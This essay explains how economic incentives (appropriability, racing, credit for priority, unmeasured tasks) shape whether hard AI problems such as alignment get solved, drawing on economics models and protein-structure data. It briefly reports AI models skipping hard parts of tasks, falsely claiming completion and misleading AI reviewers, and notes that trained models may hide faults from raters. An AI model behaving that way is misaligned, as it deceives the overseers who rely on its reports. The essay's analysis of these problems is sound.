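# Incentives and the supply of effort for solving hard technical problems in AI

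## What it means for effort to reach a hard problem

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Researchers in the field have known for years about faults that they cannot fully fix. Language models produce false statements that sound confident, image classifiers fail on pictures altered slightly to fool them, and neural networks lose old skills as they learn new ones. Companies work on such faults when they expect a better product to sell, and academics do so when they expect publications and credit. It is an open question whether those rewards reliably bring people and money to the hardest problems, or whether some problems are named and written about without being solved.

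Anyone who forecasts the future of AI has to take a view on whether hard technical problems will get enough effort. Many assume, without arguing for it, that once people notice a serious problem, they will work on it until they solve it. This assumption surfaced in a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had objected that the phrase "doom is the default" takes as its baseline a world in which hardly anyone works on safety. One commenter asked why, if a way to avoid disaster exists, nobody had published the plan after twenty years. Another answered that no plan is needed, since people got through the twentieth century without a nuclear catastrophe and had no detailed plan for doing so. The first commenter took twenty years without a solution as a sign that the problem is hard, while the second trusted that enough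 effort would be made. Neither inference is safe until we know how much work people did on the problem and where that work stopped.

### Five stages between a fault and a fix

A problem that ends well passes through five stages, and it can stall at any of them.

1. Identification: somebody notices the problem and states it publicly, before anyone commits resources to fixing it. It stalls here when the people who see the fault have a reason to keep quiet, or when nobody can see it.
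2. Precise statement: somebody turns the complaint into a question whose answer others would recognise. It stalls when the complaint remains a word like "trustworthy" that every research group reads in its own way.
3. Investment of effort: people, money and computing power go into solving the problem, as distinct from talk about it. It stalls when everyone agrees that the problem matters and everyone has something more rewarding to do.
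4. Solution: somebody finds a method that works. It stalls when the effort is real and the ideas fail.
5. Adoption: developers build the method into the systems people use. It stalls when the fix is slow or expensive, or makes the product worse at something customers like.

Work on a problem need not follow this order. Engineers sometimes fix a fault that nobody has described clearly, and a company may adopt a partial solution and then stop funding the rest.

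In machine learning, a problem is often stated precisely as a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. Newcomers then know what to work on and funders can see who is ahead, so effort tends to follow. But the scoring rule also comes to define the problem. If it misses part of the original problem, researchers can reach a perfect score without making progress on that part.

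Effort is also scarce in the early stages of work on a problem, for reasons that have little to do with money. The physicist Michael Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) discusses what he calls vision papers, which describe and explore a possibility, as Alan Turing's did for machine intelligence. They usually lack data and the hard results their fields expect. Colleagues tend to ask why the author doesn't do real work, and few people write such papers. Nielsen adds that the person who conceives a thing is often the wrong person to build it. David Deutsch was well placed to imagine quantum computers but readily says he is not the one to make them. Nielsen is writing about new technologies, but his point plausibly also applies to fixing faults in existing ones. Someone good at stating a problem may have neither the skill nor the incentive to solve it, and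 those who could solve it may be waiting for a statement they can use.

### What makes a problem hard

People use "hard" to mean at least four things. One is that a problem needs an idea nobody has had. Extra researchers help with such a problem only by giving more people the chance to have the idea.

A problem may also take a long time to solve without needing great insight. In *2023*, a 2026 essay about views he had formed three years earlier, the policy analyst Dean Ball asks the reader to imagine a dry planet that is about to get rain, and a superintelligent machine that must predict exactly where every river and lake will lie in fifty years. Ball argues that no amount of intelligence could provide the answer sooner than waiting the fifty years. Few engineering problems are that extreme, but some faults in a machine show up only after long use.

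For some problems, possible solutions are expensive to test. Ball points out that better models of the world usually come from experiments and start-up companies rather than from thinking very hard. Experiments and start-ups take time and often a lot of money. If a single trial requires training a large model from scratch, a university group with a good idea may never find out whether it works.

The most awkward hard problems are those with no agreed check for success. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes tasks where human experts often disagree about the result, no program can usefully score it, and checking the work may be little easier than doing it. Alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, is partly like this. In an interview with 80,000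 Hours, a career-advice organisation that runs a podcast, Ball said that in a world where AI was producing great wealth, it would be very difficult to tell whether the alignment problem had been solved. He doubts that a final solution exists and expects people to "muddle through", improving things a little at a time.

Money helps more with some of these difficulties than with others. A rich company can pay for expensive tests, and it can shorten a long project somewhat by running parts of it in parallel. But when nobody can check whether an attempt succeeded, the company cannot tell which of its attempts worked, and its customers cannot pay extra for the better one.

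### Hard or merely untried

Decades without a solution are poor evidence, on their own, that a problem is hard. Suppose that each year of one researcher's work has a small chance *p* of solving the problem, and that *e* researchers work on it at any time. The expected wait for a solution is then roughly 1/(*pe*) years. The wait is about ten years if a hundred researchers each have a one-in-a-thousand chance per year, or if a single researcher has a one-in-ten chance. An outsider can't tell these cases apart from the wait alone, but halving it takes a hundred more researchers in the first case and one more in the second.

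The commenter who pointed to twenty years without a plan relied only on the length of the wait. His argument also needs an estimate of *e*. The growing number of papers on AI safety does not provide one, because many of them may address easier, related questions.

In his favour, researchers avoid problems they think hopeless, so neglect is itself weak evidence of difficulty. Their absence is informative if experts tried the problem for a few months and gave up, but hardly informative if they never tried because the work would not lead to a publication or a sale. *p* also changes over time, because better tools can make a hopeless problem easy while its reputation stays the same. The clearest evidence would come from a case in which the effort changed suddenly and the problem did not.

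### Whether companies will supply the work

Most debate about incentives in AI has been about alignment. Optimists about the market argue that companies will do alignment work because they need reliable products.

Ball concluded that alignment is closer to a car's powertrain, which makes the car go, than to an airbag, which is purely a safety feature. He would let a model represent him to other people only if he trusted its judgement, so a developer that improves the model's judgement has more to sell. He bets that markets will reward better alignment for the foreseeable future, but his bet concerns only the technical question of whether developers can make a neural network hold to a given set of values. He leaves the questions of which values to use and who chooses them to philosophy and politics. Nicholas Decker goes further in *AI Alignment is the Default*, arguing that an aligned AI is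 simply a capable one and that the same techniques produce both. If Decker is right, alignment is not a separate problem that anyone could neglect.

Besiroglu argues on more economic grounds that automation is profitable when a machine can work without much human oversight, and that alignment widens the range of tasks for which this is possible. He cited two training methods as evidence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards higher ratings. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers against a set of written principles. Both methods made models safer, and in his view both helped to make them commercially valuable.

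People who sell AI make the same case. "No one says 'we want a less safe product,'" Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said in an interview summarised in Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (2025) credited the company's focus on safety with helping it win large business customers. That is some evidence that safety sells, although business customers may well use "safe" to mean that the product will not embarrass them. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, admitted difficulty balancing safety against commercial pressure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (2026).

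Sceptics accept much of this. Nielsen lists the same two training methods as cases of the market working. His model for such cases is the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. After several Comets crashed, sales never recovered, and rival manufacturers studied the failures and built much safer aircraft. The danger to customers was immediate and obvious. Nielsen finds that markets do much worse when harm is slow, spread thinly or hard to measure, as with asbestos, leaded fuel and carbon dioxide. Refrigerators show both patterns. Early models used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons. This removed a danger that buyers could understand but caused damage to the ozone layer that they couldn't see.

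Several sceptics think AI is heading the same way. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky describes how companies provoke a model into false or harmful answers and then penalise it for them, which makes such answers much rarer. He disagrees with observers who conclude that the market has taken care of safety, noting that the models behave more safely only as far as anyone can tell. This training removes only the faults that raters notice, so a model that has learned to hide a fault will get the same good rating as a model without one.

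Greenblatt reports something similar from his own use of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks that were hard to check, they skipped the trickier parts, claimed to have finished, and wrote summaries that misled other AI systems he had set to review the work. He thought the models' ability to make their output look good was improving faster than their ability to make it good. He notes that this is one person's experience on unusually difficult tasks. In April 2026 he estimated about a 70% chance that such behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, partly because it interferes with uses that customers pay for. He also thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on tasks that are very difficult to check, and he doubted that commercial incentives alone would fix it there.

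There is a second gap even when everyone can see the danger. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who made the decision. The essay *Adam Smith meets AI doomers* gives the example of a noisy bakery. Each purchase adds almost nothing to the noise, so customers buy its cheaper bread, and the bakery thrives although everyone might prefer a quieter street. The whole public cannot bargain with an AI company the way a few neighbours can bargain with one baker. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Ryan Baker, 2026) quotes a larger example, in which a criminal uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, while the company is worth $800 billion. Even if the victims took everything the company had, they would bear more than four fifths of the loss, so the company has that much less reason to spend money on preventing it. Economists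 have formal models of this shortfall.

The example comes from Dean Ball, who also made the powertrain comparison. The two are consistent because he expects markets to reward a model that does what its user wants, but not to guard against rare disasters that fall mostly on strangers. Much of the disagreement between optimists and sceptics shrinks once it is clear which problem each has in mind. Jessica Dai made a similar point about the choice of problems in The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* (2023). She argued that because OpenAI and Anthropic have products to sell, it is doubtful whether their approaches to alignment suit the catastrophes they say they want to avert.

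People still disagree about how many of the hard problems are profitable to solve. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* distinguishes alignment "taxes", which are safety measures that cost a company something, from alignment "windfalls", which also make it money. Competing companies will treat taxes as inefficiencies to cut and will adopt windfalls unprompted. Decker in effect holds that nearly every safety measure is a windfall, but a sceptic need only believe that a few important ones are taxes.

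### How the speed of progress bears on it

Some sceptics grant that companies would eventually work on the neglected problems, but worry that they would do so too late. Whether they are right may depend on how fast AI improves. If progress is gradual (a "slow takeoff"), early forms of the alignment problem will appear in systems that are commercially important but too weak to cause a catastrophe. Customers will complain, and companies will put far more people on the problem than any charity could hire. If progress is abrupt, the danger will not become much more obvious before it arrives, and most of the work will fall to people who were already worried.

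The Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford, drew two conclusions from this. People who can influence the speed of takeoff should push for a slow one, because much more safety work would get done. Safety researchers should nevertheless aim their present work at a fast takeoff, because so little work would be done in that case that each extra piece would count for more. Someone confident of a slow takeoff would instead choose work by trying to guess which parts of the problem industry will leave alone.

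That guess is hard to make. In the thread under Besiroglu's post, one participant agreed that capitalism could take over many parts of alignment, but noted that reasonable people disagree about which parts, and that the hard ones may emerge in an inconvenient order. Gradual progress also helps less if companies respond to each complaint with a patch. If a company gets a self-driving car to behave well through a thousand separate corrections, it learns little about the next kind of machine.

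Knowing that a system is dangerous may not be enough to stop its release. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) gives two reasons. The person who decides whether to release it may gain a great deal while bearing only a small part of the risk. Holding back also achieves little if competitors will deploy something similar anyway.

Finally, research takes calendar time as well as labour. Training people in a new field is slow, and some results depend on earlier ones. If the dangerous period lasts *N* years and the research takes *N* + 1, the work will finish too late unless somebody starts before there is market demand for it.

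## Why theory expects firms and researchers to favour some problems

Around 1960, economists worked out why a company might leave alone a valuable problem that it knows about and could solve. Richard Nelson made the argument for science in "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959). Basic research, which aims at understanding rather than a particular product, often produces results that are useful in several industries. The company that paid for a result usually sells in only one or two of them, so most of the benefit goes to others. In "Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention" (1962), Kenneth Arrow extended the argument to all kinds of invention. He treated an invention as information and asked what happens when its owner tries to sell it.

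### What a company can collect

Information is hard to sell. Buyers cannot tell what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. Anyone who pays for it can pass it on at almost no cost. Patents help, but they cover only part of an invention's value. Arrow gives the example of a test showing that a certain metal resists heat. A patent might let the discoverer charge manufacturers who use the metal, but another inventor may also benefit by hearing of the result and testing related metals. A law that charged that inventor, and everyone who built on the inventor's work, would be impossibly complicated. Basic research is useful mainly to other researchers, who are hard to charge for it, so Arrow expected companies to underfund it more than any other kind.

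Kenneth Arrow thought risk further discouraged investment in research. A company can't insure against a research project failing, because researchers who are paid either way have less reason to make it succeed. Shareholders can reduce their risk by spreading their savings over many companies, but then the managers who run the research no longer receive the full reward for their decisions.

Appropriability is the share of a solution's total value that whoever pays for it can capture. Its effect is easiest to see in a formula. Let *p* be the chance that a project succeeds, *V* the total value of a solution, *a* the share of that value the company captures, and *C* the cost of trying. Let *d* be a discount for delay, which is 1 if the payoff is immediate and smaller if it comes later. Then:

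private return = *p* · *a* · *V* · *d* − *C*

social return = *p* · *V* · *d* − *C*

Suppose a company can work on one of two problems. Each costs 10 to attempt and pays off at once (*d* = 1). Problem A is a fault that the company's customers complain about. Problem B is a deeper fault that is harder to fix. Fixing it would be worth ten times as much, but nearly all the benefit would go to rivals and the public.

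| | *p* | *V* | *a* | Private return | Social return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 0.5 | 100 | 0.4 | 20 − 10 = +10 | 50 − 10 = +40 |
| Problem B | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 3 − 10 = −7 | 100 − 10 = +90 |

The company chooses A, although B would do more than twice as much good. It knows every number in the table and is not being short-sighted. It would break even on B if it captured 10% of the value instead of 3%, and it would prefer B to A only if it captured more than 20%.

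A general subsidy for research does not change the company's choice. If a government paid half the cost of every project, A would earn the company 15 and B would still lose 2. The government would have to subsidise B specifically. It could use a push incentive, such as a grant, which pays for research in advance, or a pull incentive, such as a prize, which pays for a result once it exists. A grant of 7 would let the company break even. A prize would have to be 70 to do the same, because the company has only a one in ten chance of collecting it, and a cautious company would want more.

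In a comment printed with Arrow's paper, Charles Hitch, an economist at the RAND Corporation, compared two ways the US military had bought aircraft. Before the Second World War, the Army Air Corps announced what sort of aircraft it wanted, and companies built prototypes at their own expense. The winner got a production contract, while the others lost what they had spent. By Hitch's time, the Air Force was choosing among drawings and then paying for the development. Companies risked nothing, so they promised too much, and competition ended once the Air Force had chosen one. But a new aircraft or missile by then cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion to develop, and no company could risk that much on a contest.

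Delay can discourage work on a problem as much as low appropriability does. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a payoff ten years away is worth about 39% of its face value today. If B took that long, its social return would fall from 90 to about 29. A company with a higher discount rate than society's would also turn down some slow projects that are worth doing for society. Economists have looked for this effect in cancer trials.

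Estimates of *a* vary a good deal. Okumura (2026), in *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation*, cites earlier work that put the social return on American companies' research at 55.0% and the private return at 20.7%, which implies that companies kept about 38% of the value. His own estimate for companies that patent is a social return 6.24 times the private one, or a share of about 16%. Most of the difference arises because the earlier method counts sales that an innovator takes from its rivals as part of the innovator's return. Okumura's result depends heavily on estimates of how much knowledge leaks to other companies. He finds that without this leakage, nearly all research by companies with a small market share would be worth less to society than it costs.

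Companies choose A over B because *a* varies across problems. If *a* were 16% for every problem, companies would do too little research, but they would still rank equally costly projects by *pV*, as society would. So even a precise average of *a* would not be enough to identify which problems companies neglect.

### When too many people chase one problem

Low appropriability leads companies to do too little. Competition for a prize can lead them to do too much, all on the same problem.

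Suppose solving a problem is worth 100 and the winner captures all of it, so *a* is 1. Each company that enters pays 10 to try and has an independent 0.5 chance of success. If several succeed, each is equally likely to have been first. With *n* entrants, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5^*n*, so each entrant's expected prize is 100 × (1 − 0.5^*n*)/*n*. Companies keep entering as long as this expected prize is more than 10. It is about 11.1 with nine entrants and would fall to 9.99 with a tenth, so nine enter.

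Society gains from another entrant only if the entrant raises the chance of a solution. The first adds 50 in expected value, the second 25 and the third 12.5. The fourth would add 6.25, which is less than the 10 it costs, so three entrants would be best. With three, the expected value less the costs is 87.5 − 30 = 57.5. With nine, it is 99.8 − 90 = 9.8. The six extra companies spend 60 in total to raise the chance of a solution from 87.5% to 99.8%. Each of them considers the average share of the prize and ignores that most of its own share comes from reducing what the others can expect to win.

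If those six had worked independently on problem B instead, the chance of at least one solving it would have been 47%, giving an expected value of about 469 for the same cost of 60.

Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, build this mechanism into a model with many problems and a fixed number of researchers. Researchers spread across problems until the expected payoff per researcher is the same on each, whereas the best allocation would equalise the value that one more researcher adds. As a result, too many work on the "hot" problems and too few on others. In one version of the model, where researchers never move on to a new problem, a better allocation would produce up to about 20% more value. The loss can be much larger when they do move on, because each time a problem is solved, the others working on it must bear the expense of starting on a new one.

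Patents do not limit how many people work on an unsolved problem, because a patent gives its holder rights to the solution and nobody owns the problem itself.

"Hot" in this model means a high expected return per researcher. A problem can be hot because its solution is valuable or because it is easy or cheap to solve, so researchers in the model can crowd into easy problems of modest value. The model does not by itself explain why the most valuable problems are neglected, because Hopenhayn and Squintani assume that companies capture the full value of every solution (or the same fraction of each). Problem B, with its low *a*, falls outside their model.

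*R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) models how competition can draw companies to quick projects over more valuable ones. Suppose that in an epidemic a vaccine is worth 10 and a drug is worth 6, and that whichever arrives second loses half its value because the first has already met part of the need. Starting with the vaccine yields 10 + 3 = 13, while starting with the drug yields 6 + 5 = 11. With enough companies at work neither project takes long, so all of them should begin with the vaccine. But in a race of *N* companies, each has only a 1/*N* chance of winning whatever remains after the first success. The more rivals a company has, the more it wants to be first with something, which favours the drug if it is quicker to find. Higher rewards for a whole field attract more companies, which can speed the field up while shifting more of its effort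 to less valuable projects.

A quick patch for a fault in an AI system is plausibly like the drug in this example. It arrives sooner than a fix for the underlying cause, and once it exists, customers will pay less for the better fix.

Bryan and colleagues also fitted their model to data on hundreds of Covid-19 projects from the first half of 2020. They estimated that 74% more companies would have worked on vaccines if a planner had directed them for the public good. Only a small part of that gap (10.2%) would have remained if companies had captured the full value of their inventions. By this estimate, companies' inability to capture that value distorted the work far more than racing did.

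Companies do not always prefer the easy project. *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) finds two biases in a more general model. Companies race towards easy projects of low value, but they also take on difficult ones when they can keep a larger share of the proceeds. Working on a difficult problem therefore does not show that a company's incentives are sound. Correcting both biases is hard for a government because it would need to know what else companies could have invented, and patents and ordinary prizes depend only on what they did invent.

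### Other reasons the market may choose badly

Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, argues that competing companies and scientists can systematically favour the wrong technology, though he accepts that they are better than governments at trying out new methods. One cause is externalities, such as harm to others that a producer doesn't pay for. If nobody charges for carbon emissions, inventors will put too much work into engines that burn fossil fuel. Another cause is differences in markups, the gap between a product's price and the cost of making it. Companies invent more where markups are high, and in medicine they appear to be higher on cures than on prevention. His example is Yervoy, a melanoma drug that went on sale in 2011 at $120,000 for four doses and extended life by about four months. He also mentions effects on inequality, which inventors have no reason to consider, and the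 difficulty of getting many companies to switch to a better approach at the same time.

One of the causes Acemoglu gives is that a research community may value some breakthroughs above others because they are exciting or good for a reputation. He suggests that many AI researchers most admire systems that match human performance at some task, which draws effort towards replacing workers and away from tools that help them. He doesn't try to measure this, because an outsider can hardly tell a fad from justified enthusiasm. If the field also admires new abilities more than repairs, a technical fault could be neglected even where fixing it paid well.

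In Acemoglu's model, a field can become easier to work in as more scientists join it and as past advances accumulate. Each scientist takes the others' behaviour as given, so a field can keep an early lead after the reasons for it have gone.

*Basically Trapped* (Konrad, 2025), a preliminary working paper, is a newer attempt to include basic research in a model of the whole economy. Some companies in the model do basic research, and the rest do applied research with either high or low productivity. Konrad finds no market outcome in which basic research takes a noteworthy share. A large subsidy raises that share, and the results of basic research then make applied companies more productive too. But the low share without a subsidy follows partly from his assumptions that basic research is the least productive kind for the company that does it and that much of the benefit goes to others. It also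 fits poorly with a figure he cites, that private companies carry out about 22% of basic research in the United States.

### Researchers who work for credit

Academics compete mostly for credit, and under a custom called the priority rule they give most of it to whoever publishes a result first. Two philosophers of science have defended the rule as a way of dividing labour, though it looks wasteful because a group can work well for years and lose nearly all the credit to another that publishes a week earlier.

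Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that scientists who want credit may divide themselves among rival methods better than scientists who want only the truth. Suppose nine people are working on a problem and have two methods, at most one of which works. The first has a 0.6 chance of being right and the second 0.3. If everyone backs the likelier method, the field has a 60% chance of success. People who want credit will notice that a 0.6 chance of credit shared among nine is worth less than 0.07 each, while anyone who tries the second method alone has a 0.3 chance of getting all the credit. They will switch until six are working on the first method and three on the second, when everyone can expect a 0.1 share of the credit. If three people are enough to make the right method succeed, the field's chance of success is now 90%.

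Michael Strevens argued in 2003 that a second discovery of the same thing is worth little to society. A rule that rewards only the first discoverer therefore rewards people roughly in proportion to what they contribute.

Kitcher's argument works for rival methods of solving one problem. Across several problems, the rule of crediting whoever publishes first can draw nine researchers to a problem where three would be best, because each newcomer ignores what the others lose. The rule also gives little credit for checking someone else's result or for showing carefully that a promising method fails. A scientist who expects a rival to publish first has a reason to hurry and work less carefully, as economists have found in structural biology.

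Credit also depends on what other people can observe. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the case of an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In their most extreme example, all tasks are equally tiring per hour, and the employee is willing to do a fair amount of work without a bonus. On a flat salary, he will divide his hours however the employer asks. If the employer then offers even a small bonus for the measured task, he moves all his hours to it. The employer may do better by offering no bonus, or by giving the two tasks to different people.

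In machine learning, the measured task is usually raising a benchmark score. Unmeasured tasks might include finding out why a method works, or whether it still works on inputs that the benchmark lacks. By Holmström and Milgrom's argument, a larger reward for the score could reduce work on those questions even if researchers care about them. Similarly, a scoring rule that gives marks for lucky guesses and none for admitting ignorance leads language models to guess.

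*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also models the reviewers. Authors choose between work designed to get accepted and exploratory work whose reception is less certain. Reviewers choose between checking carefully and judging quickly from outward signs of quality. Quick reviews make writing for acceptance more rewarding. Papers written for acceptance take little effort to produce, so they can add to the reviewers' load and make quick reviews more tempting. In both groups, a practice spreads when it is more rewarding than the alternative.

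Suppose that authors do better by writing for acceptance once more than 40% of reviews are quick, and that reviewers do better by reviewing quickly once more than half of authors write for acceptance. A field that starts below both thresholds will move towards exploratory work and careful reviews, and will stay there. A field that starts above both will move towards safe papers and quick reviews. Authors in that field gain little by exploring, since reviewers will not notice, and reviewers gain little from the extra work of checking carefully. Both groups can do well by their own standards while the value of the published work falls.

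A small reform may therefore achieve nothing, because the field returns to where it was. The effects of a larger one can last after its funding ends, if it has moved the field past the boundary between the two outcomes. Liu and colleagues think AI makes the bad outcome more likely, because it makes convincing papers easy to produce. They cite a deliberately hostile test in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers. They also note the load on human reviewers at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, which had 19,525 submissions and 76,139 reviews in 2026. But the numbers they use in the model are only illustrative, and nobody has yet measured which side of the boundary a real conference is on.

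### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

The models so far assume that everyone knows the chance of success. Researchers rarely know it, and after a failure they may not know whether the idea was bad or the problem was hard. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Nicholas Wu, 2026) studies how someone in that position should search for a solution.

In the model, a solver can pay a fixed cost at any time to think up a new approach. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and the solver can't tell which. Work on a flawed approach never succeeds, while work on a valid one succeeds at a random time, which comes later on average for harder problems. If the solver knows how hard the problem is, the best plan is to give each approach the same amount of work before moving on, and never return to an earlier one.

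When a problem's difficulty is unknown, it is worth returning to abandoned approaches. In one of Wu's numerical examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. The solver works on the first approach for 1.06 units of time without success. By then the chance that it is valid has fallen to about 41%, and the chance that the problem is hard has risen to 60%. The solver then spends the same time on a second approach, again without success, and the chance that the problem is hard rises to about 69%. Failure is weaker evidence against an approach when the problem is hard, so the chance that the first approach is valid also rises slightly, to 43%. The solver now works on both approaches for a while and only then pays for a third.

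This helps with the earlier question of whether a problem is hard or merely untried. Dropping an approach does not show that it fails, and returning to an old idea is not necessarily stubborn. A solver who thinks that even a hard problem is solvable should keep looking for new approaches, however long the run of failures. If hard problems are impossible, the solver should stop adding approaches after a certain number. Researchers often don't know which case they are in.

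Wu then adds an investor who gives the solver a share of the value of success. The solver does all the work of thinking up approaches but receives only part of the reward, so he stays too long with each approach and tries too few. Low appropriability therefore affects how people search as well as whether they search. The investor can offer a larger share for early success, because an approach started early remains useful later. But both become more pessimistic as failures accumulate, and the investor may have to raise the share to keep the solver exploring. In some cases the best contract tolerates early failure, or even rewards it.

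Partial success can also reduce the effort spent on a problem. *Incentives for Collective Innovation* (Curello, 2023) models a group whose members share a technology and divide their time between using it and improving it. Everyone benefits from an improvement, so each member is tempted to leave the work to others. An improvement also makes the technology more profitable to use, so members give up more earnings when they spend time improving it further. After a small advance, they can cut their effort so sharply that all of them end up worse off than they would have been without it. Curello finds that such a group can do better if members are free to discard small advances. Researchers might similarly stop working on an AI fault once a patch has made it tolerable, although companies keep many of their improvements to themselves, which weakens the effect.

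### The case for markets

The theory of underinvestment has to explain why companies do so much research. The forum post *R and D is a huge externality* raises this puzzle, assuming that companies collect something like 2% of the value of new technologies. Part of the answer is that a company's expected return depends on *a* · *V*, so a tiny share of an enormous value can be enough. If *V* is 10,000 and *p* is 0.1, a company that captures 2% can expect 20, which is twice the cost of 10 in the earlier example. The value of language models may well be enormous, so a low *a* alone does not show that companies will leave the models' faults unfixed.

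Large companies can also raise *a*. When DuPont chemists discovered nylon during basic research, it proved useful in the company's textile, car and military equipment operations. A big AI developer is in a similar position if one improvement in training helps its chatbot, its coding tools and the models it rents to other businesses. Arrow saw another advantage in size, since a corporation with many small projects can absorb the failures and so insure itself.

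Companies have other reasons to pay for research they cannot fully own. AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* summarises an article by the economist Nathan Rosenberg, who thought that taking part in a research community is often the best way to keep up with it. In some markets, such as those where the government is the only buyer, basic research also shows the customer that a company is competent. Either motive could lead a company to study a problem even if it expects rivals to copy the solution.

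Competition should also reward reliability. Suppose a model makes one mistake in every hundred tasks, and each mistake costs the customer $1,000. A customer who knows this would pay up to $10 more per task for a model without the fault. The first developer to fix it can collect much of that money until rivals copy the fix. The price then falls and customers keep the gain, but developers who haven't copied the fix must do so or lose customers, even though it no longer earns them much. This works only if customers can tell which model is more reliable and bear the cost of the mistakes themselves.

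A dominant company can be the best placed to capture the value of a solution and still have the least need for one. Arrow compared a monopolist with an inventor who licenses his work to a competitive industry. If the monopolist earns 60 a year and an invention would raise that to 80, the invention is worth only 20 a year to it. The outside inventor has no existing profit to lose, so he could collect the full 80 in royalties if the improvement is large enough. Arrow found that even the outside inventor has too little incentive when an invention is very large, because he can't charge for all of the benefit to consumers.

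### What the models take for granted

Nearly all of these models begin with a list of problems that somebody has already noticed and stated precisely. They cover the investment of effort and, in Wu's case, the search for a solution. They explain little about why a fault might go unnoticed, or why a complaint might never become a question that people can work on. The formula is also of little use for problems with no agreed test of success.

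In most of the models, people also know the odds. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, regrets that he and Arrow had treated uncertainty this way. In many of the cases that he and others later studied, the people involved had not imagined the path the research eventually took, so they could hardly have assigned it a probability. If so, a company deciding whether to work on problem B has only a hunch to use in place of *p* in the formula, and companies with different hunches may together cover more problems than the theory predicts.

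Nelson also regrets that economists describe universities as a remedy for market failures. Universities have their own traditions and reasons for choosing problems, which a theory that starts from profit leaves out. He came to doubt the distinction between basic and applied research as well. He argues that most academic science takes place in fields with practical aims, including computer science. Models that sort companies into basic and applied may therefore describe machine learning badly.

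Arrow expects too little research, while models of a race with free entry predict too much. Companies may favour easy problems because they can finish them first, or difficult ones because they can keep more of the value. Which effect is larger for a given fault in an AI system depends on the captured share (*a*), the number of rivals and how soon extra people stop being useful, and theory does not give values for these. The explanations do predict different responses to a change in rewards. If companies neglect a problem because *a* is low, a purchase guarantee should bring them to it. If academics neglect it because it earns no credit, the same guarantee will do little unless the work also leads to publications. To separate these explanations, an economist needs a case in which one reward changed while the problems stayed the same.

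## How scientists and firms responded when rewards changed

Nobody assigns scientific credit or drug patents at random, so economists studying the effects of rewards have to look for natural experiments. Sometimes two groups do the same work under different rules, or two equally good applicants get different funding decisions because the budget for one ran out sooner. Most of the good examples come from biomedicine, where public records show who worked on what, and when.

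### The race to publish protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They usually grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it, and build a model of the atoms that fits the pattern of scattered X-rays. Growing the crystal is slow and depends partly on luck. Fitting the model mostly takes patience, and the scientist decides when it is good enough. Most journals require authors to upload the structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication.

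Hill and Stein (2024), in *Race to the Bottom*, used the archive to test whether important proteins attract more competitors and whether competition makes the work worse. To estimate how important a protein had looked before anyone solved its structure, they predicted how highly the first paper on that structure would rank by citations after three years. They based this prediction, which they call the protein's potential, on facts researchers could have known in advance, such as the protein's type, the organism it comes from and the number of papers already written about it. Potential accounts for only about 18% of the variation in actual ranks.

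Hill and Stein could also measure the quality of the work without asking anyone's opinion. One measure is resolution, the finest detail visible in the X-ray data. Another is how well the model fits the roughly one-tenth of the data that the team sets aside before fitting, much as machine learning researchers hold back test data. A third is the number of places where the protein in the model bends at implausible angles. The archive's software calculates or checks all three, so authors cannot inflate them. Hill and Stein combined them into one index.

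Their sample contained 20,435 structures, each the first for its protein. They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. Low-potential proteins had about a 6% chance of being in a late race, in which a second team had already uploaded its structure when the first team's became public. For high-potential proteins the chance was nearly 4 percentage points higher. The work after the X-ray stage typically took 1.8 years, and teams finished it about two and a half months sooner for high-potential proteins. The structures they produced for these proteins were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Quality also drops among projects led by the same scientist, so the drop does not come from careless scientists choosing high-potential proteins.

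Difficulty probably explains little of why the structures of important proteins are lower in quality. Larger proteins are usually harder to solve, but adjusting for size reduced the estimated effect on quality by only a tenth. Human proteins attract more races than other proteins and are slightly simpler on average, yet their structures are about 0.2 standard deviations worse.

The most convincing check uses scientists who have less to gain from being first. Since the early 2000s, public funders have paid structural genomics groups to solve a wide variety of proteins, partly to make later structures easier to find. These groups published papers on only 19% of the structures they deposited, compared with 83% for everyone else. Quality fell less steeply with potential in these groups than among other scientists, which suggests that difficulty alone doesn't explain the lower quality of structures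 of important proteins. Both groups did about equally good work on the least important proteins, and the gap widened as potential rose. From this difference, Hill and Stein estimate that competition lowers the quality of high-potential structures by about 0.4 standard deviations and shortens the work by over four months.

Quality still fell somewhat with potential in the genomics groups. Important proteins may be harder in ways that size does not capture, or these groups may also care a little about priority, in which case 0.4 is an underestimate. The groups also chose simpler and less studied proteins on average, so the comparison is less controlled than an experiment would be.

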